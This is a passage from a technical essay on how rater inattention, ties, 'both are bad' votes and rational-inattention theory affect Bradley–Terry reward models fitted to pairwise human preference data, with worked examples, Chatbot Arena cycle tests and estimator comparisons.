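With three responses, there are three pairs and the model has three attention probabilities. Each candidate ranking therefore gives three equations in three unknowns, so a wrong ranking can fit exactly. With four responses, there are six pairs but only four attention probabilities, so a wrong ranking can fit exactly only if the two extra equations happen to hold. With ten responses, there are 45 pairs and ten probabilities, which leaves 35 extra equations.

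Suppose that a fourth response, d, ranks below the others, with γ(d) = 0.3. The odds that d loses are 5 to 1 against a, 3.33 to 1 against b and 2.22 to 1 against c. The comparisons among a, b and c already fix the three probabilities under the rival ranking c, a, b. If d goes at the bottom of that ranking, γ(d) would have to be 0.20 to match the odds against a, 0.15 to match those against b and 0.06 to match those against c, so no single value works. Placing d higher fails too, and of all 24 rankings of the four responses, only the true one fits.

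Different rankings can coincidentally give the same odds, and one such case is quite natural. If raters notice each of the four responses with probability 0.5, the better response has odds of 2 in every pair. Moving d from the bottom of the ranking to the top and lowering γ(d) to 0.2 leaves the odds in every pair unchanged. The same is possible with any number of responses if raters are equally likely to notice each of them.

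Under monotonic attention, every ranking fits every set of win rates, so a ranking recovered from the same pairwise data must come from the model's added assumptions. These are that each response has one fixed probability of being noticed, that responses are noticed independently, and that someone who notices neither response looks again. I would put little weight on such a ranking, because a developer who doubts any of the three assumptions has no reason to prefer the ranking that satisfies the leftover equations.

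Horan (2019), in *Random consideration and choice*, studies the same look-again model and proves that choices from menus of two and three options identify both the ranking and every γ, without any "neither" answers. The proof uses how a third option changes the odds between the other two. In the running example, the odds of a over c are 3.75 when the menu has only those two. Adding b raises them to 7.5, because b takes choices from c, which ranks below it, and none from a. Adding c leaves the odds of a over b at 3, and adding a leaves the odds of b over c at 2.5. In any set of three, only the middle-ranked option changes the odds between the other two, and it shifts them toward the best option.

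Menus of three would also distinguish between the two rankings that fitted the pairs. If the true order were c, a, b, adding a to the menu of b and c would cut the odds of b over c from 2.5 to 1.25. If it were a, b, c, the odds would stay at 2.5. Horan's theorem doesn't cover pairs alone, so it doesn't show that forced pairwise comparisons are enough to recover preferences. It shows that varying the menu can replace the "neither" option, and that the analyst can even work out how often choosers would have picked it.

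Horan also warns that this is unusual. In most models with an option to choose nothing, leaving out the "neither" answers loses information. The clearest case is multinomial logit with "neither" as an option with its own utility. Forced choices still reveal the differences in utility between the other options, but not how good an option must be to beat "neither".

### Not noticed or not good enough

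Even when the data fit independent consideration perfectly, γ need not measure attention. Manzini and Mariotti point out that the same probabilities arise if a person notices everything but is "in the mood" for option a only with probability γ(a), and would otherwise rather choose nothing than a. Choices alone don't reveal which explanation is right, but the two imply different reactions when a waiter brings a diner a better dish than the one they ordered. The diner would be pleased if they had overlooked the dish on the menu, but not if they weren't in the mood for it.

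Reward modellers have mostly taken "neither" to mean that both responses are unacceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a "reject all" option to the comparison and fit the logit model just described. A response's reward is then the log odds of choosing it over rejecting everything, so a response with a reward of zero is just acceptable for that prompt. This fixes the level of the rewards, which ordinary pairwise comparisons don't determine. A system can then decline to answer when none of its candidates scores above zero, instead of returning the least bad one.

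For the 60–20–20 split, their model assigns a reward of ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, to a and 0 to b. This is the third explanation of the same shares, and the three predict different results when raters see each response alone.

| Explanation of the 60–20–20 split | Raters accept a alone | Raters accept b alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raters overlook responses, and a is better | 60% | 50% |
| Raters overlook responses, and b is better | 75% | 20% |
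| Raters consider both and reject what falls short | 75% | 50% |

Showing only a no longer settles which response is better, because a 75% acceptance rate is consistent with either response being better. The developer also has to show b alone. If raters overlook responses, only the worse response will be accepted more often when shown alone than when shown with the other, whereas both will be if raters consider both responses and judge with some noise.

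Developers who collect such answers don't always use them. According to Rho and Lee, annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark that neither response was valid, but the developers removed those samples before training.

### "Both are bad"

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, offers four buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models the last option by adding a fictitious bad model with a score of zero. The probability of a "both are bad" vote is then 1 / (1 + e^s + e^t), where s and t are the two real models' scores on the prompt. Two models that score 0 get this vote a third of the time, and two that score 2 get it about 6% of the time. As in Rho and Lee's model, this gives the scores a fixed zero.

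However, the standard that this zero represents can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share of ties stayed flat, and during 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did too. The rise in "both are bad" votes also appeared among the same voters over time, and controlling for the kind of prompt barely reduced it.

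In Chen and colleagues' account, a voter presses the button when both answers seem to fall below that voter's threshold. The share can therefore rise because voters raised their thresholds, or because they looked more closely and found more flaws. Chen and colleagues count both as becoming pickier and don't try to separate them.

If closer reading is part of the explanation, more attention leads Arena voters to choose "both are bad" more often. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, more attention always means fewer "neither" answers. An analyst who put Arena's "both are bad" shares into the square-root formula would therefore conclude that voters' attention was falling every month, when it may have been rising.

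The drift can be corrected because it affects most models alike. Chen and colleagues estimated it from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend on a model's own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer who wants a stable zero could therefore keep showing raters some fixed pairs for reference.

### Ties

A tie button asks about the difference between the responses, and the usual models assume that raters press it when the difference is small. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two such models, one by Rao and Kupper from 1967 and one by Davidson from 1970. In the Rao–Kupper version, a response wins only if it clears a margin α:

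P(a wins) = σ(r(a) − r(b) − α) and P(b wins) = σ(r(b) − r(a) − α)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Suppose that a wins 50% of comparisons, b wins 10%, and 40% are ties. The Rao–Kupper formulas give a reward difference of 1.10. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares models of this kind with another common method, which counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. That method gives a 70–30 split and a difference of 0.85. Discarding the ties gives odds of 5 to 1 and a difference of 1.61.

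Which of these is right depends on why raters called a tie. If ties come only from raters who missed the difference, and missing it is unrelated to which response they would have preferred, then discarding ties leaves the votes of those who saw the difference, and 1.61 is the best estimate. If ties come from raters who saw everything and found the responses nearly equal, discarding them exaggerates the gap. Discarding ties can remove many comparisons. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which compares answers by fixed rules instead of human judgement, drops every tie and keeps 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. A tie there means the answers did not differ under the rules, so inattention is not a cause.

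Evidence from human votes only partly supports the "too close to call" reading. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that draws on Arena's platforms were hardly more common between models with similar ratings than between models further apart. Draws were 37% more likely on queries that a language model had graded as very easy, and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions of later votes slightly more accurate.

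These results are evidence against treating a draw as a sign that two models are equally good overall. The two answers may still be equally good, since a strong model and a weak one will both name the capital of France correctly. Tang and colleagues also treat draws as a single category, so their figures may mix true ties with "both are bad" votes.

A tie button also does not separate Xing's two kinds of hard comparison, close and hidden, because a rater who misses a wrong dose in one response may sincerely call the two responses equal.

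### Skips and thumbs

A skip button is closest to what Manzini and Mariotti had in mind, since it lets a rater who hasn't taken in enough to judge move on without stating a preference. But raters may also skip because they don't understand the topic, because both answers are poor or because the choice is too close. A developer could separate these reasons by asking raters to choose between "I didn't read both", "too close" and "both unacceptable". Only the first would be evidence about consideration, and raters who are paid to read have an obvious motive not to select it.

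Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only partly match the single-option menus that the identification proof needs. In the model, a chooser rejects a lone option only by failing to notice it, whereas someone who clicks thumbs down has normally looked at the response and disliked it. Giving no rating is the closest equivalent to not noticing, but people leave responses unrated for many other reasons. To use accept-or-reject answers as the table above does, a developer would have to collect them from the same kind of raters, on the same responses and under the same instructions as the pairwise comparisons.

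Even then, single-option menus show only whether raters overlook whole responses. If every rater misses a wrong dose in a response, that dangerous response can look better in both kinds of data.

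## Rational inattention and the Bradley–Terry formula

In Manzini and Mariotti's model, people have no control over what they notice, but raters have some, since they can skim two responses or check every claim in them. In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in papers from 1998 and 2003, people choose how much to learn, and what to learn about, by weighing the benefit of a better choice against the effort of learning. Under the most common measure of that effort, the theory leads to the Bradley–Terry formula, but the formula's scores no longer measure value alone.

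### Learning at a cost

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study a person who must pick one of several options without knowing what each is worth. A state is a full list of the options' actual values. The person starts with a prior, which gives each state a probability. They can then ask any questions, in as much or as little detail as they like, before taking the option that looks best.

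The more uncertainty an investigation removes, the more it subtracts from the person's payoff. Matějka and McKay measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, −Σ p ln p, summed over the probabilities p of the states. Entropy is zero when the person is sure of the state and largest when all states are equally likely. The model subtracts λ for each unit by which the person expects to reduce entropy. One way to justify this measure is to imagine that the person learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which subtracts the same amount. The expected number of questions is then proportional to the reduction in entropy.

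It would be wasteful to learn something that doesn't affect the choice, so an optimal strategy can be described by how often the person picks each option in each state. With two options, let P(a | v) be the probability of picking a in state v, and let P(a) be the average of this over all states, weighted by the prior. The person maximises the expected value of their pick minus λI, where

I = the average over states of P(a | v) ln[P(a | v) / P(a)] + P(b | v) ln[P(b | v) / P(b)]

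I is zero if the person picks a equally often in every state, which they can do without learning anything.

Suppose the person picks a slightly more often in state v, and b slightly less often. For each unit of probability they move, they gain v(a) − v(b), the difference in value between the options in that state. Their choices also become more closely tied to the state, which adds λ(ln[P(a | v) / P(a)] − ln[P(b | v) / P(b)]) to the cost. At the optimum the gain equals the added cost, and rearranging gives

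ln[P(a | v) / P(b | v)] = (v(a) − v(b)) / λ + ln[P(a) / P(b)]

The first term is the value gap divided by the cost of information, λ, so the attention multiplier β is 1/λ. The second term, η, is a default tendency. It reflects how often the person would pick each option across all the states they thought possible, and it does not depend on what the options turn out to be worth.

If the person can't tell the options apart before investigating, the default is zero and the formula is exactly Bradley–Terry. Matějka and McKay prove this for any prior that stays the same when the options are swapped. This condition is harder for raters to meet than it seems, because they can see at a glance which response is longer or has bullet points.

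### What the scores contain

Suppose raters have learned that the longer of two responses is better 70% of the time. The better response is worth 2 more than the other. The table shows how raters would choose at different information costs if they followed the theory.

| Information cost λ | Pick the longer response when it is better | Pick the longer response when it is worse | Default towards the longer response |
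|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 96% | 30% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 97% | 84% | 2.63 |
| 2.5 | 100% | 100% | no finite value |

As reading takes more effort, raters' choices depend less on the value gap and more on the default. At λ = 2, most raters pick the longer response even when it is worse. They aren't biased in the usual sense, because their belief about length is correct and reading more closely would take more effort than it is worth to them.

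A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices returns value divided by λ, plus the default. In the third row, the model scores the longer response 1.63 higher when the shorter one is better by 2.

Bradley–Terry can still fit the choices exactly. Xing shows that it does if λ is the same for every pair and the default in each pair is the difference between two numbers, one for each response. Each response's score is then its value divided by λ, plus its own number. All cycle sums are zero, so the test that exposed independent consideration does not detect the default's effect on the scores. A taste for familiar formats could enter the scores in this way. If λ differs between pairs, the cycle sums are generally not zero, and a later section discusses what the fitted scores mean in that case.

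The cost of information, λ, also changes the unit of the scores. Doubling every value has the same effect on choices as halving λ, because people learn more when more is at stake. The relevant stakes are the rater's own, and a rater who is paid the same for every comparison may have little to gain by finding the better response, however much the developer cares about the answer.

### Where the formula fails

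The last row of the table is a corner solution. At λ = 2.5, the raters are already confident enough in the longer response that reading isn't worthwhile, so they always pick it. The log odds are infinite and contain no information about value. The same happens when a rater knows in advance that one option is worse in every state. In both cases, the formula assigns zero probability to the losing option in every state, including any state where it is better.

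The formula also fails when the rater already knows the value gap. Someone who knows that a is worth 0.1 more than b has nothing to learn and picks a every time, but Bradley–Terry would predict a split close to 50–50. In the theory, people choose inconsistently between similar options only because they haven't found out which is better. Xing therefore uses the equation with β and η as an approximate description of raters, one that the theory motivates but doesn't strictly imply.

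The formula holds separately in each state, so it can describe many raters judging the same two responses if they share a prior and an information cost, but not an average over different pairs. At λ = 1, the raters in the example pick the longer response in 76% of all comparisons. The log odds of that share are 1.17, which is the default. An analyst who had only this share would learn what raters expect of long responses, but not how good any of them are.

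The logit form comes from measuring the cost of information by entropy. Matějka and McKay note that the total cost needn't be proportional to the reduction in entropy. If each unit of information costs more than the one before, the formula still holds with λ as the cost of the final unit, but λ then changes with the task. Other measures of information produce other formulas. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) derives optimal behaviour for a wide family of these measures and relates some cases to well-known models of random choice, such as nested logit, in which some options are closer substitutes than others.

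### Random tastes or costly attention

Economists often interpret the random error behind Bradley–Terry as variation in taste, meaning that a person who picks b likes it better at that moment. Matějka and McKay derive the same formula by assuming that tastes are fixed and attention takes effort.

*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) extends this result beyond the logit. It covers every model in which a person adds a random amount to the value of each option and picks the highest total, as long as the random amounts can take any values and don't depend on the options' values. For each such model, the paper constructs a measure of information cost that leads a rationally inattentive person to choose with the same probabilities. The construction starts with the expected value of the highest total, which depends on how the random amounts are distributed.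 A standard mathematical transformation (the convex conjugate) turns this into a generalised form of entropy, which is used to define the information cost. If the random amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, the result is Shannon entropy again.

The match also works in the other direction for any information cost in this class. Each option's value in the random-taste model equals its value in the inattention model plus a constant for that option, and the prior affects the random-taste values only through these constants. For the logit, the constant is the logarithm of how often the person picks the option overall.

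The published version, *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), more carefully limits the equivalence to "one given prior over states". While the prior stays fixed, even an analyst who observes choice probabilities in every state can't use them to distinguish people with random tastes who see everything from people with fixed tastes for whom attention takes effort.

Suppose a beats b by 70–30 and there is no default. If the split comes from differences in taste, 30% of raters prefer b, and full information about both responses would leave the split unchanged. If it arises because careful reading takes effort, the raters who chose b did so by mistake, and full information would move the split to 100–0. A developer might want to give the 30% the kind of response they chose in the first case, but treat their choices as errors to correct in the second.

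The two accounts can predict different choices when the prior changes, because inattentive people adjust their defaults and their reading. Adding an option is one way to change the prior. Matějka and McKay describe a person choosing between a safe option and one that is better only in an unlikely state. Finding out the state isn't worth the effort, so the person always takes the safe option. Adding a third option with a large gain in one state and a large loss in the other makes it worth finding out, and the person then sometimes discovers that the neglected option is best. The neglected option's share rises because another option was added, which violates regularity and so can't happen in a random-taste model.

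Pairwise choices can't reveal this or other differences between kinds of attention. Fosgerau and colleagues give the example of a shopper who learns how fresh all the vegetables are by looking at any one of them. In a larger menu, such spillovers change which options compete most closely, and nested logit describes the result. When the menu is a pair and looking at either option gives information about both, nested logit reduces to ordinary logit with a different λ.

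### Choices when the truth is known

Caplin recommends also collecting state-dependent choice data, which record how often people pick each option in each state. The analyst must know the truth about the options, but the chooser does not have to. Psychologists have collected such data since the nineteenth century, for instance by asking people which of two weights is heavier.

In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2014 working paper, published 2015), Caplin and Dean use these data to test rational inattention without assuming a particular cost of information. In the basic version, the analyst also knows the prior and the payoffs. Caplin and Dean prove that some cost function can explain a person's choices if and only if the choices satisfy two conditions.

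The "no improving action switches" condition concerns a single task. Whenever a person picks an option, it must be the best one given what they appear to have learned. Suppose a rater knows that the longer response contains an error 80% of the time and the shorter one contains it the other 20%. The rater picks the longer response 70% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it has the error. The rater fails the condition, even though they are right 70% of the time in both cases. When they pick the longer response, it is sound only 37% of the time, so they would do better to switch to the shorter one on those occasions.

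The "no improving attention cycles" condition compares tasks. Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states and two tasks in which a wrong choice pays nothing. In the first task, the right choice pays 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, and the person is right two-thirds of the time. In the second task, the right choice pays 10 in either state, and the person is right three-quarters of the time.

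The person earns 10 on average from the first task and 7.5 from the second, a total of 17.5. If they had swapped the strategies, using the more careful one where the stakes were higher, they would have earned 11.25 and 6.67, a total of 17.92. Their total cost of attention would have been the same, because they would still have used each strategy once. So no cost function can make their behaviour optimal. With more than two tasks, the condition rules out gains from any reassignment of strategies among the tasks. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that the condition is a special case of the axiom economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases are consistent with maximising utility on a budget.

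### The experiment with coloured balls

Caplin and Dean tested the theory on students at New York University. Each student looked at a screen of 100 red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could always be right. Students faced each of four tasks 50 times and received the payoff from one of the 200 questions, drawn at random.

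In the first experiment, 46 students saw a screen with either 49 or 51 red balls, each equally likely. The prize for a correct choice was $2, $10, $20 or $30, depending on the task. Accuracy rose from 62% at the lowest prize to 77% at the highest. Only one student significantly violated the condition on switching actions, and 83% showed no significant violation of the condition on attention.

A second experiment reproduced the effect of adding an option. Adding a third action made the number of red balls more important. In the state where a previously unpopular action paid slightly more than the safe one, the share of students picking it rose from 23% to as much as 39%. In a third experiment, with 24 students, the number of red balls was 29, 31, 69 or 71. When the prize for telling 29 from 31 was high, students did so correctly 77% of the time, compared with 67% when it was low. The corresponding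 rise for 69 and 71 was smaller and not statistically significant.

These results support the idea that people adjust their attention to the stakes, but they fit poorly with a constant λ. Under the Shannon formula, a prize 15 times as large should make the log odds of a correct choice 15 times as large. Accuracy would then rise from 62% to above 99.9% at $30. The observed log odds rose by a factor of about two and a half.

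Some of the shortfall may arise because the data pool students of different ability, or because $30 is worth less than 15 times as much to them as $2. The simplest explanation within the theory is that each further gain in certainty takes more effort than the last. For raters, the conversion from value to score would then depend on how much they think is at stake, so reward differences from casual and high-stakes comparisons would not be on the same scale.

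An analyst who knows how many balls were red can also separate the default from the response to value. Averaged over the four prizes, students chose the action that was right for 49 red balls 75% of the time when there were 49, and 38% of the time when there were 51. The log odds are 1.10 and −0.49. If the Shannon formula holds, with the same λ and default in both states, half the difference between them (0.79) is the value gap divided by λ, and their average (0.30) is the default. The theory gives no reason for a default here, since the two actions were equally good bets before the students looked. Without knowing the number of red balls, an analyst would have seen only that students chose this action 56% of the time.

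### How much of the cost can be recovered

Even with these data, Caplin and Dean can only place bounds on the cost of attention. In the first experiment, raising accuracy from 62% to 77% was worth 15% of the prize. If we treat the students as one person who values money in proportion to its amount, the extra attention must have cost at most $4.50 (15% of $30), because that person chose to give it when the prize was $30, and at least $0.30 (15% of $2), because they chose not to when the prize was $2. Each question had only a 1 in 200 chance of counting, so the actual range is 0.15 to 2.25 cents a question. Tasks with prizes in between can narrow such a range.

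The data reveal what someone learned only to the extent that it affected their choice, so the person may have learned more. They also can't show whether learning more always costs at least as much as learning less, or whether learning nothing is free. Caplin and Dean prove that if any cost function explains a set of choices, one with both properties does too.

The test also extends to cases in which the analyst knows neither the payoffs nor the prior. Some patterns of choice violate the conditions whatever the payoffs are, so the theory remains testable. But measuring the cost in dollars requires payoffs in dollars.

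### Planted errors

A developer could collect state-dependent data from raters by using comparisons with a known answer. In the simplest version, the developer copies a good response and changes a dose in the copy from right to wrong. Some raters see the wrong dose on the left and others on the right. Nobody prefers a wrong dose, so a rater who picks the flawed copy has made a mistake, and random taste can't explain the choice.

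The two texts need to be otherwise identical, because if the flawed response were also friendlier, raters might notice the error and choose that response anyway. The developer knows which copy is better, but not how much better raters would say it is. As with the coloured balls, the two placements let the developer separate the default from the value gap divided by λ, but not the gap from λ. Paying raters a bonus for each correct answer would put a known sum at stake, but it would also make them read more carefully than usual.

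Such a test could supply what was missing from the 70–30 example in the first section, an estimate of how often raters notice a difference. Suppose raters pick the sound copy 75% of the time. If those who notice the error always choose correctly and the rest flip a fair coin, half of all raters noticed it. If raters also notice the difference between two ordinary responses half the time, the value gap behind a 70–30 split is 2.20, but if they notice it 80% of the time, the gap is only 1.10. The estimated gap therefore depends heavily on whether raters notice ordinary differences as often as planted errors.

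For the test to work, raters must expect the same things in both kinds of comparison. In the theory, people decide how closely to read based on what they think they might find. If raters know that a tenth of their comparisons contain a planted error, checking doses becomes more worthwhile in every comparison, so the test changes the attention it is meant to measure. Raters who can recognise test items may read only those carefully. The developer would need to make planted errors look like real ones, keep them about as common, and avoid special penalties for missing them.

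The planted errors must also be about as hard to find as the differences that matter in ordinary comparisons. Caplin and Dean could rearrange the balls at random and treat every screen with 49 red ones as equally hard, but errors in text vary far more in difficulty. In *The Economics of Attention*, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) review the psychology and conclude that attention is a series of constraints at different levels of processing, although a single limit can be a useful simplification. A rater may reliably spot a misspelled name and still miss a flawed argument. Planted misspellings would then be a poor test of how well that rater judges arguments, and a developer would need separate tests for each kind of flaw.

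Developers can plant only errors they recognize, and attention may matter most in comparisons where nobody on the project could say which response is better. An estimate from planted errors probably overstates how often raters catch the flaws in those comparisons, since an error that a developer can write deliberately is likely to be easier to find than one everyone has missed.

Finally, an average catch rate doesn't show how much raters differ. If 75% of choices are correct, every rater may notice half the errors, or half the raters may notice all of them and the others none. In the ball experiment, 15% of students made mistakes on fewer than a tenth of the questions, well below the overall rate. Caplin and Dean could measure this because each student repeated each task 50 times. A rater who has found the wrong dose once will remember it, so a developer would have to give each rater many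 different texts with errors of similar difficulty.

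## Reward models fitted when attention varies between comparisons

Developers fit reward models mostly to ordinary comparisons, where some differences are obvious and others take work to find. Xing examines what this does to the scores. The starting point is the formula that rational inattention suggests, applied to each comparison separately:

log odds of choosing a over b = η + βΔ

Δ is again the value gap. The attention multiplier β and the default tendency η may both vary between comparisons. Bradley–Terry with rewards equal to value is the special case in which η is always 0 and β is always 1.

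### When one score per response fits

Xing's cycle test gives the exact condition for a Bradley–Terry model to fit. When a set of responses to one prompt is connected by comparisons in which neither side wins every time, one score per response reproduces all the log odds if and only if those log odds sum to zero around every cycle.

If the scores r fit exactly, the log odds around the loop from a to b to c and back to a sum to (r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)), which is zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. The same holds for a loop of any length.

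For the other direction, suppose every cycle sum is zero. We give one response, c, a score of 0. We score any other response by following a chain of comparisons from it to c and adding up the log odds along the way. Every chain gives the same total, because going out along one chain and back along another makes a loop, or several loops joined together, and each loop sums to zero. Write r for the score and ℓ for the log odds. For any compared pair a and b, one chain from a to c steps to b first and then follows b's chain, so its total is ℓ(a over b) + r(b). This total must equal r(a), so r(a) − r(b) = ℓ(a over b), as required.

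If attention, β, is the same in every comparison and there are no defaults, scores equal to β times value fit the choice probabilities exactly, so the scores differ from the values only in their unit.

The defaults described in the previous section also keep every cycle sum at zero, because each response has its own pull and the scores absorb it. They can still make the reward model rank a pair wrongly. With β = 0.5, a response that is better by 1 leads by 0.5, but a pull of 0.8 towards its rival turns that lead into a deficit of 0.3.

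The test also needs comparisons that form loops. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, counts n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates among n responses but only n − 1 free scores. Ten responses give 45 win rates and 9 free scores, so the win rates must meet 36 conditions for the scores to fit them. Two responses give one win rate and one free score, which can always be set to match it. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the items in preference datasets for language models are typically unique pairs of a prompt and a response. A developer who collects one comparison per prompt has no loops to check, however much attention varies.

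### Right majorities, wrong ranking

When the cycle sums are not zero, a developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model and get scores. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and the log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number.

Such numbers would arise, for example, if A were long and B and C were short. Raters can compare B and C at a glance, but comparing either with A takes effort. With ε = 0.4, the figures are as follows.

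| Pair | Value gap | β | Log odds | Share choosing the better response | Gap in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.12 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.98 |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.11 |

The majority is right in every pair, yet the fitted model ranks B above A.

To see how this happens, fix C's score at 0 and call the other two x and y. Maximum likelihood makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. For small log odds t, the probability of winning is close to 1/2 + t/4, so if all pairs are equally common the conditions become

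(x − y) + x = ε + ε, for A's wins

(y − x) + y = −ε + 5ε, for B's wins

The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3. The log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. Differences between fitted scores must sum to zero around the loop, so the fit subtracts a third of the excess, 5ε/3, from each of the three log odds. This turns A's lead of ε over B into a deficit of 2ε/3.

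Xing proves in general that, near even odds, Bradley–Terry fitting finds the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log odds in squared error, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The remainder is the cyclic part, which no set of scores can represent. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced this decomposition to the study of rankings and noted that the resulting score generalises the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how well they do on average against all the others.

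Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the link to Borda without assuming small log odds. If every pair is equally likely to appear, a Bradley–Terry model with unrestricted scores ranks responses by their average win rate. In the example, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. B ranks above A because it beats C easily, and that has no bearing on whether B is better than A.

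The fitted ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. If the developer collected one and a half times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the fit would put A first, even with the same raters reading in the same way.

### What the win rates identify

The reversal is a failure of the estimator. With no defaults and β above zero, the log odds always have the same sign as the value gap, so the majorities in the example identify the correct ranking, A, B, C, and a developer could read it directly from them.

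This kind of failure can occur without inattention. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study voters who never make mistakes but disagree with one another. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can fail to recover a consistent majority ranking even when the reward function can be a polynomial of any fixed degree.

Other estimators keep the majority ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) fits rewards to the majority's choice in each pair instead of to the individual votes, which preserves the majority ranking whenever there is one. However, when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, this rule can rank a response below one that every voter likes less. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) sets up a linear programme whose solutions avoid both this fault and the failure to preserve a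 majority ranking. Both methods need a reliable majority in each pair. If a dataset has only one vote per pair, that vote is the majority, so fitting to majorities is the same as fitting to individual votes.

No estimator can recover the sizes of the gaps between values. Xing's non-identification result is that, without defaults, any values in the right order fit the data, because the multiplier in each pair can be set to the log odds divided by the assumed gap. If defaults are possible, values in any order fit, because the defaults can account for any mismatch. All three rows below reproduce the log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2 exactly.

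| Values of A, B, C | β for A–B, A–C, B–C | η for A–B, A–C, B–C |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0.044, 0.04, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.4, 2.4, 3 |

The difference between the top two rows matters because training maximises average reward. A language model could, for example, always produce B, or produce A half the time and C the other half. With the values in the top row, the two policies have the same average reward. With those in the middle row, the mixed policy's average is five times as high. The bottom row reverses the whole ranking, so trusting the majorities requires assuming that defaults are absent or small. Showing responses in random positions corrects for a preference for the left-hand side, but not for a tendency to choose long answers or familiar formats.

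### How many labels low attention costs

Xing also measures the information in a single label using Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probability of the data responds to a change in the quantity being estimated. Let q be the probability that the rater chooses a. If the developer already knows β and η, the information one label gives about the value gap is β²q(1 − q), which is at most β²/4. Halving a rater's attention therefore cuts the maximum information per label to a quarter.

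If the developer knows neither Δ nor β, the information takes the form of a matrix:

q(1 − q) × [ β², βΔ ; βΔ, Δ² ]

The matrix's determinant is zero, since β² × Δ² equals (βΔ)², so its rank is at most one. Labels on a pair therefore provide information only about the product βΔ. Raising Δ by 1% and lowering β by 1% leaves the choice probability almost unchanged. If η is also unknown, there are three quantities to estimate and no additional information.

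Even finding out which response is better gets expensive. Suppose there is no default, β is known, and the gap is either δ in favour of a or δ in favour of b. Xing proves that any method that errs with probability at most α needs a number of labels

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

With δ = 1 and an error rate of 5%, the bound is 324 labels at β = 0.1 and a little over 3, so at least 4, at β = 1. A plain majority vote needs more than these minimums, about 1,080 labels at β = 0.1 and 11 at β = 1. Either way, a tenfold drop in attention raises the number of labels needed roughly a hundredfold. A developer with a fixed budget could get much more from paying each rater to read more carefully than from hiring more raters.

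Extra labels help only if the default is really zero. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 contributes 0.1 to the log odds, so a default of 0.15 towards the worse response is enough to give that response the majority of labels. More labels would then make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

The same calculation shows that a developer who selects pairs with near-even splits might collect labels with little information about value. Under Bradley–Terry, these pairs give the most informative labels, but a pair can also split evenly because β is close to zero, and then its labels carry almost no information about value. Xing extends the bound to distinguishing among many candidate reward functions, including when the developer chooses each comparison based on earlier answers. The sum of β² over the labels roughly limits accuracy, and careful selection can't raise that sum if attention is low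 on every comparison that matters.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing ran the cycle test on votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as an option. The dataset had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. These pairs form 43 independent loops.

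Sampling noise makes cycle sums differ from zero even if Bradley–Terry is true, so Xing fitted the model, used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes, and compared them with the real ones. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log odds in the real votes, against an average of 2.5% in the simulated ones. In 0.8% of simulations, the share was at least as high as in the real votes (p = 0.008). The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair, though it was weaker at 50 (p = 0.046). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened it more, to p = 0.06.

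This is good evidence that the votes don't come from a single score per model, but one score per model is nearly good enough for predicting who wins on Arena. The best scores lose only 0.0034 bits per vote, when a vote can carry up to 1 bit, and part of that loss is sampling noise. No single loop stood out.

A small misfit is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because a bias tied to a particular model, such as the pull of an attractive style, does not change the cycle sums. As Xing acknowledges, a significant misfit does not show that attention is the cause.

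### Cycles from pooling people and prompts

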